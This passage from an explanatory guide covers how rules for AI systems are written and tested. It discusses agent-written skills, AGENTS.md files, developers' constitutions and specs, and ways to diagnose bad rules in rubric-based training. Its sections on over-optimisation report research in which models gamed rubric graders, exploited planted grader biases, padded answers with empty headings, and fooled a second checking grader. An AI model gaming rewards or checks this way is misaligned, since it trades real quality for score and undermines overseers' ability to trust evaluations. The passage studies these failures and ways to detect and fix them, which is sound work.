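SkillsBench also tested three configurations with skills that the agent had written for itself just before the tasks. All three did worse than with no skills. The table gives these results and those from a study of coding agents, in percentage points relative to no guidance.

| Test | Guidance written by people | Guidance written by a model |
|---|---|---|
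| SkillsBench: Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| SkillsBench: Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| SkillsBench: Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |
| Coding tasks from 12 lesser-known projects, average of four agents | +2.4 | −2 |
| Coding tasks from 11 popular projects, average of four agents | Not tested | −0.5 |

Some agents never found the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing that they needed for the task, and some confidently wrote down the wrong method. *SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the benchmark found an average loss of only 1.3 points. The tasks and configurations have changed since then, so the difference doesn't mean models have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the current set shares 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 had new instructions, skills or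 environments.

SkillsBench also compares two sources of information. The people who wrote the skills knew things the agent didn't. An agent that writes its own skill before starting has only what it already knows and what it can see, so the skill adds no new information and may entrench a mistake.

Models write more useful guidance once they have seen results. In the SynAct experiments, a stronger model wrote the conventions after looking at failures, and they raised accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch asked a small model to review ten scientific papers and graded the reviews against ten criteria. The average score was 0.17 without a skill, 0.47 with a vague one-line skill and 0.82 with one that an expert had prepared. A language model then revised the vague skill after reading which criteria the reviews had failed, and the score rose to 0.85.

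The difference between 0.85 and 0.82 is within the margin of error. The revising model had also received feedback from the same grader and rubric that later scored the result. With another grader, the revised skill scored 0.74 and the expert's 0.78. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback can turn a poor skill into a decent one, but it doesn't show that the expert is unnecessary. Writing the ten criteria also required someone who knew what a good review contains.

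#### Files that describe a software project

Many programmers leave a file called AGENTS.md in a project for coding agents to read. It usually describes how the code is organised, which tools to use and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, and the companies that make coding agents recommend writing one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested these files on two sets of tasks. The first had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files, and the second had 300 tasks from 11 popular projects without them. Four agents attempted each task once without a file and once with a file that a language model had generated. The agents also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' files.

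Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the generated ones lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). That is only modest evidence, because the researchers made four such comparisons and one of them could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. They report a 7% advantage for the developers' files in their introduction, but the averages in their results imply about 4.4 points.

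Generated files increased the cost of each task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. The agents acted on what they read. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and hardly ever otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code. But descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help them reach the relevant files any sooner, probably because an agent can learn the layout by looking through the project.

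The study measured only whether the finished code passed its tests. Following a file's instructions to write code in the team's style or never to store passwords in plain text may make no difference to that score. The researchers had also asked an agent to rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which may have supplied some of what a file would have added. All the projects were in Python, which models handle well. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

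How an agent is given the file may also matter. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes another study that found agents took less time and processed less text, but says that study didn't control for how the file was delivered. The paper therefore compares giving an agent the whole file at the start with giving it hints about where to look.

Skills and project files gave such different results partly because a good skill contains a procedure that the agent doesn't know, while much of a typical AGENTS.md file describes code that the agent can read for itself. The clinic's agent can find out from the files which folder holds the letters, but not that patients have complained about receiving bad news on a Friday evening, unless someone writes that down.

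### How much to leave to judgement

Developers of general-purpose models also have to decide how many rules to write. A model that answers millions of people will encounter cases that its developers didn't foresee, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents explaining how they want their models to handle such cases.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It argues that judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations, whereas people can follow a rule rigidly even where it no longer serves its purpose. It accepts that judgement is harder to predict, understand from outside and evaluate. It therefore recommends clear rules when mistakes would be severe, when there is reason to doubt the model's judgement, and when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive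 to manipulate the model.

The clinic faces the same choice on a small scale. In an invented example, 1,000 conversations mention chest pain, and 50 of them are real emergencies. The others come from students, novelists and people who pulled a muscle. If the model follows a rule to always tell the user to call an ambulance, it catches all 50 emergencies but gives 950 needless warnings. Using its judgement instead, it misses one emergency and gives 50 needless warnings.

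| Cost of a missed emergency, if a needless warning costs 1 | Rule | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 950 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,050 |

The rule is better only if a missed emergency is more than 900 times as bad as a needless warning. That seems plausible for chest pain, but not for a rule about when to suggest a multivitamin. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people who see the warning every time will eventually stop reading it.

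The rule is also easier to check. A tester can search 1,000 answers for the warning in a few seconds. To check the model's judgement, a doctor has to decide whether each conversation was an emergency. If she wants to be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 2% of emergencies, she needs to test it on about 150 real emergencies and find no misses.

Manipulation is another reason for firm rules. If a user can find out a dangerous dose by claiming to be a nurse, people will lie about being nurses, and the model usually can't check. Under a fixed limit, the claim makes no difference, so a real nurse can't get the information either.

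*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. Each policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. OpenAI describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults. For example, a fixed rule prohibits the model from helping a user make a bomb. The policy against abuse is only a default, so the model can normally insult a user who asks it to for fun.

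Letting people change defaults lets OpenAI handle some unforeseen cases without rewriting the document. It works when the person changing the default knows what suits the situation and bears the consequences. It works less well when a user's request could affect someone else, or when nobody has given an instruction and the model has to work out what the default was meant to achieve.

The debate about rules and judgement may exaggerate the difference between the two approaches, since Anthropic's constitution also has fixed limits. Yuval Shany observes in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution set out broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also contains hard constraints, ranked priorities and examples of decisions. The companies therefore disagree less about whether to have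 rules than about how to guide a model where no fixed rule applies, with explanations or with defaults that others can change.

Anthropic now puts more emphasis on explanations than it did in its earlier constitution, which was basically a list of principles. According to The Decoder, the company concluded that its models needed to understand why certain behaviour matters as well as what to do, and it uses the new constitution to create training data. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the document the final authority, with which all other training and instructions should agree. The reason for a rule shows when the rule stops applying, for a language model as for a robot arm. For example, "Tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, because minutes matter in a heart attack" gives a model grounds for responding differently to a novelist asking about a character's chest pain.

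These are developers' arguments about their own products, and neither depends on an experiment comparing a model trained on explained principles with one trained on rules alone. Publishing a principle also doesn't mean a model has learned it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the models people use don't yet fully reflect it.

The clinic can combine the approaches by writing one rule that includes both its limits and the reason for it. Its doctor might write, "If someone describes chest pain that they or a person near them has now, tell them to call an ambulance, because minutes matter. If you can't tell whether the pain is happening now, ask, and give the warning in the same message." The model still has to judge who is in pain, but it doesn't have to decide what to do when it is unsure. A tester can check the unclear cases almost as easily as under the original rule, and the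 model can still help the novelist with his chapter.

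## Testing the trained system and withdrawing bad rules

A well-written rule about chest pain can still make the clinic's assistant worse, and the assistant's training score may not show it. The developer usually first notices a sign of a problem, such as a rising score that the doctors don't believe or a strange answer to an unusual patient. The same sign can have several causes, so she needs a test that tells them apart before she changes anything.

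### The score rises but independent judgement doesn't

*Over-optimisation* means continuing to raise a measured score after it has stopped tracking what people wanted. Detecting it requires a second measure that is not used in training.

Rao and Callison-Burch tracked scores while training a small model to follow complicated instructions. The model went through the same 321 prompts five times. Its average rubric score rose from 0.774 on the first pass to 0.825 on the third, then fell to 0.793 on the fourth and 0.698 on the fifth. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the score peaked at 0.795 after 25 steps and fell to 0.629 by step 45, below the untrained model's 0.756.

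The rubric score itself fell during training, so this isn't a clean case of over-optimisation. The remedy was to keep the version from before the decline. But that version had gained most on style and format, which a model can often improve without improving the content, so the gain may have depended on the grader.

When a different grader, GPT-5.4-mini, marked new answers, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023. The trained model scored 0.795 again, but the untrained model's score rose to 0.772. Scores improved on 25 prompts, fell on 18 and stayed the same on 38. If training had made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time (p = 0.243).

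Rao and Callison-Burch call the check inconclusive. The answers and the grader both changed, so the check can't show how much of the shrinkage came from the grader. They also warn that the p-value of 0.032 for the original gain isn't adjusted for their having chosen the best version. A cleaner check would have both graders mark the same saved answers, using prompts that weren't used to choose the version.

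When graders disagree, the training grader may be crediting things that aren't in the answer, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these causes with a panel of three stronger models, which marked answers with the same rubric and also compared them without it. Their method suggests the following readings:

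| Training grader | Stronger graders, same rubric | Judges without the rubric | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Score flat or falling | Either result | The training grader makes mistakes that the model exploits |
| Score rises | Score rises | Prefer the old model | The rubric leaves something out |
| Score rises | Score rises | Prefer the new model | The model has probably improved |
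| Score falls | Score falls | Prefer the old model | Training has gone wrong |

The first cause was clear when the grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% during training. Yet the grader had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria when it graded the untrained model's answers. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers that training has fitted to its mistakes. One common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

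A better grader kept the share of wrong credits between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend, but it didn't solve the second problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or keeping unwanted material out. The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

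After standard rubric training, a small model's score on detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, about whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model did the marking in both cases. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. Suppose a rubric for a child's fever gives one point each for mentioning fluids, rest, temperature and when to go to hospital. An answer that omits only the hospital advice still earns three of the four points. If the rubric gives points only when all four criteria are met, that answer earns nothing, and the model can raise its score only by adding the advice.

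Grouping the criteria this way, without rewording them, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Training with a limit that made answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone wasn't the problem. Even with the best version of the repair, the trained model scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also depends on the subject. In creative and other writing tasks, judges without a rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

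A second grader can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a study in which the trained model's answers also fooled the stronger grader meant to check them, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. Other results are more reassuring. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three different training graders produced models of similar quality. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the gains from an expert-based rubric held up when two judges from different model families marked the answers without the rubric. The clinic can also have its doctors read a random sample of old and new answers without knowing which is which.

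### Behaviour is good in training and odd elsewhere

A system that has learned a habit in place of the reason for it will do well until it meets a case where the habit no longer serves that reason. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a model trained on medical questions. Late in training, its grader gave it about 98% on those questions. On an unfamiliar set of questions, the same grader's scores rose to 72%, while scores from a stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" regardless of the question.

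Models pick up some habits much faster than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. The model began to exploit the bias between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, and never did in the other two. It exploited habits sooner when they were about as common in good answers as in bad ones than when they appeared mainly in bad answers. A short training run without trouble is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound.

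To find out whether a system has learned the habit or the reason for it, a tester needs cases where the two lead to different actions. Suppose the arm always swings left, and the laptop has always been on the right. If the owner moves the laptop to the left and the arm still swings left, it has learned to move in that direction rather than to avoid the laptop.

#### A short test of the goal

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when a few questions of this kind can prove that a robot's goal matches a person's. They count the two as matching if whatever is best by the robot's reward is also best by the person's. The proof assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot always does what its own reward favours. Each time the robot prefers the path the person prefers, its weights w must satisfy

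w · (features of the better path − features of the worse path) > 0

where the dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. The owner's weights from the earlier invented example, −3 for closeness to the laptop and −1 for path length, give these scores once a wider detour is available:

| Route | Closeness | Length | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.1 |
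| Detour | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Wide detour | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The tester asks whether the arm prefers the detour to the direct route and to the wide one. If it prefers the detour both times, its penalty for closeness must be between 0.375 and 5 times its penalty for length. An arm with a weight of −1 for each would pass, although its weights differ from the owner's, because it would choose the same route. The tester needn't ask about a path that reduces closeness by 0.4 and adds only 0.1 to the length, since any arm that passed would accept that trade. More questions are necessary only if the possible paths across the desk involve trade-offs inside the range.

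In one small simulated world, two questions were enough to check any robot that met the assumptions. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, some tests, including one with only six questions, classified robots with 100% accuracy. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the owner cares about a feature the arm doesn't measure. Suppose she also subtracts 2 points if the arm reaches across a visitor's face, which the arm doesn't measure. No visitor was present on the test routes, so this feature was 0 on all of them and didn't affect any comparison, and the arm passed. Now a visitor sits beside the ordinary detour. The owner's score for that route falls to −3.0, so she prefers the wide detour, at −1.2, but the arm still takes the ordinary one. Even a thousand more test questions would not have revealed this error if none of them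 involved a visitor.

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the robot share the same features, and they point to methods a robot can use to notice when its features don't explain a person's corrections. They also show that exact proof is impossible if the tester can only watch the robot act, because the robot might act differently next time. Nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model responds to, so a short test can find faults in the model but can't rule them out.

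If the system lacks the feature behind the rule, the fix is to add it. If it has the feature but relies on the habit instead, it needs training cases in which the habit fails. Yang and colleagues made rubric habits less rewarding by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that no template earned points every time. With about half of the criteria left out, the average score from the stronger grader late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Leaving out 60% did slightly worse in medicine than leaving out none.

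### The rule holds where someone intended an exception

The arm may take the long way round with an empty cup, or the clinic's assistant may tell a novelist to call an ambulance for his character. The tester can run each case twice, changing only the condition for the exception, such as whether the cup is full. If the behaviour stays the same, she adds the exception to the instructions and tries again. If that works, the written rule was incomplete. If the arm still takes the detour, she checks whether its input records what is in the cup.

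When the system has both the exception and the information to apply it, the reward may be at fault. She can check the reward without any training by scoring one answer that follows the rule and another that correctly makes the exception. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar check on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the reward by 0.3 points, because no criterion penalized it. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. Harmless rewording changed the reward by about 1 point, so the reward did not meaningfully discourage either the needless test or the deletion.

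To fix this, the researchers added *failure clauses*, which cancel all credit for a group of criteria under a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. The clinic could write one that applies when the assistant sends someone to hospital over a fictional pain. It should then also test cases just outside the exception, because a frightened person may also begin with "I'm asking for a friend".

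### Performance stops at the level of the teachers

A robot arm in a café that carries cups exactly as well as the waiter who taught it may just be copying him. But the performance measure, the reward or the task could also be limiting its results.

The engineer can first check the measure by scoring recordings of a better waiter. If they score no higher, the grader can't detect the improvement and needs new criteria. Next she can check how often all the attempts in a group receive the same reward, because the system learns nothing from such a group. When the ProRubric researchers merged each rubric into a single pass-or-fail criterion, about two-thirds of the groups had identical rewards. More detailed criteria can restore the differences between rewards.

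If neither check explains the plateau, she can train a second arm on results, without the waiter's examples or rules, and compare spills and delivery times. If the second arm outperforms the waiter, his teaching had become the limit. She can then use his examples at the start of training and switch to results later, as in the system that combined human takeovers with trial and error. If both arms stop improving at the same level, the motor may be the limit, or the second arm may need more practice.

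### Removing one rule at a time

An engineer can test any suspect rule the same way. She removes that rule, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two systems on cases that neither has seen. If the rule is in a language model's instructions, she can delete it and run the cases again. If the system learned the rule in training, she has to retrain it, because deleting the text doesn't undo what the system learned. She should retrain several times, since results vary between runs. In ProRubric, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 36.8 to 34.5 without the failure clauses, but scores varied by up to 2.7 points across three runs, so the clauses' benefit is uncertain.

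When rules overlap, removing them one at a time can miss their effects. If two rules both keep the arm away from customers, removing either one may change nothing, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Yang and colleagues had this problem with near-duplicate criteria, and got better results when they removed similar criteria together. The engineer should also test overlapping rules as a group.

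Suppose she tests the waiter's rule about feet in the café where he works and in a new branch with low armchairs. As before, a collision with an open cup loses 100 points and a needless stop loses 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| 1,000 new trips in each café | Collisions | Needless stops | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original café, with the rule | 4 | 65 | 465 |
| Original café, retrained without it | 12 | 20 | 1,220 |
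| New branch, with the rule | 6 | 500 | 1,100 |
| New branch, retrained without it | 7 | 30 | 730 |

If the arm makes the same number of trips in each café, keeping the rule everywhere loses about 783 points per 1,000 trips, dropping it everywhere loses 975, and keeping it only in the original café loses about 598. Had she looked only at the overall average, she would have kept a rule that seems to do harm in the new branch. In the recordings, people in low armchairs sit with their feet drawn back all the time, which may explain the harm.

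The 470 extra stops are beyond doubt, but the difference between six and seven collisions means little. This test can't rule out that the rule prevents five collisions per 1,000 trips in the new branch, which would make it worth keeping. She therefore keeps the rule in the original café and suspends it in the branch, where she puts lids on the cups while she collects more recordings. With a lid, a collision loses only 2 points, so a wrong decision does little harm.

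### Keeping a record of each rule

The engineer's successor will see a rule that applies in one café and not the other, and may tidy up the difference. A short record can prevent this:

| Item | Entry for the rule about feet |
|---|---|
| Rule | With an open cup, stop out of reach of a seated customer whose feet are drawn back |
| Purpose | To avoid hitting people who are about to stand up |
| Owner | The café manager |
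| Exceptions | Bar stools; customers who have looked at the cup and stayed seated. Suspended for low armchairs |
| Evidence | The waiter's interview, the removal test and the recording behind each exception |
| Review | In six months, or sooner if the chairs, cups, motor or camera change |

The rule's purpose is the most useful entry in its record. For example, the arm looks at feet to predict who will stand up. If a new camera can predict this directly, the successor can test whether the arm still needs to look at feet. The rule's owner should be someone who can settle a disagreement about values, such as how many delays are worth one fewer spill. The engineers who maintained XCON, where about half of the rules changed every year, would have needed thousands of such records. This is a good reason to remove rules that no longer make a difference.

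Automatic updates need the same care. Shan and Shao warn that when a model and its rubric change together, the criteria can drift and the two can reinforce each other's errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises criteria in response to the model's mistakes but preserves what the original rubric was meant to require. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one that repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. With either method, a developer can save each version of the rubric and use it to score the same set of old answers. If the scores change, she knows the standard has changed, because the answers are the same.

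A withdrawn rule should stay in the record with the date and the test that led to its removal. The waiter's advice about feet sounds sensible, so without that entry someone at the new branch will probably suggest it again.
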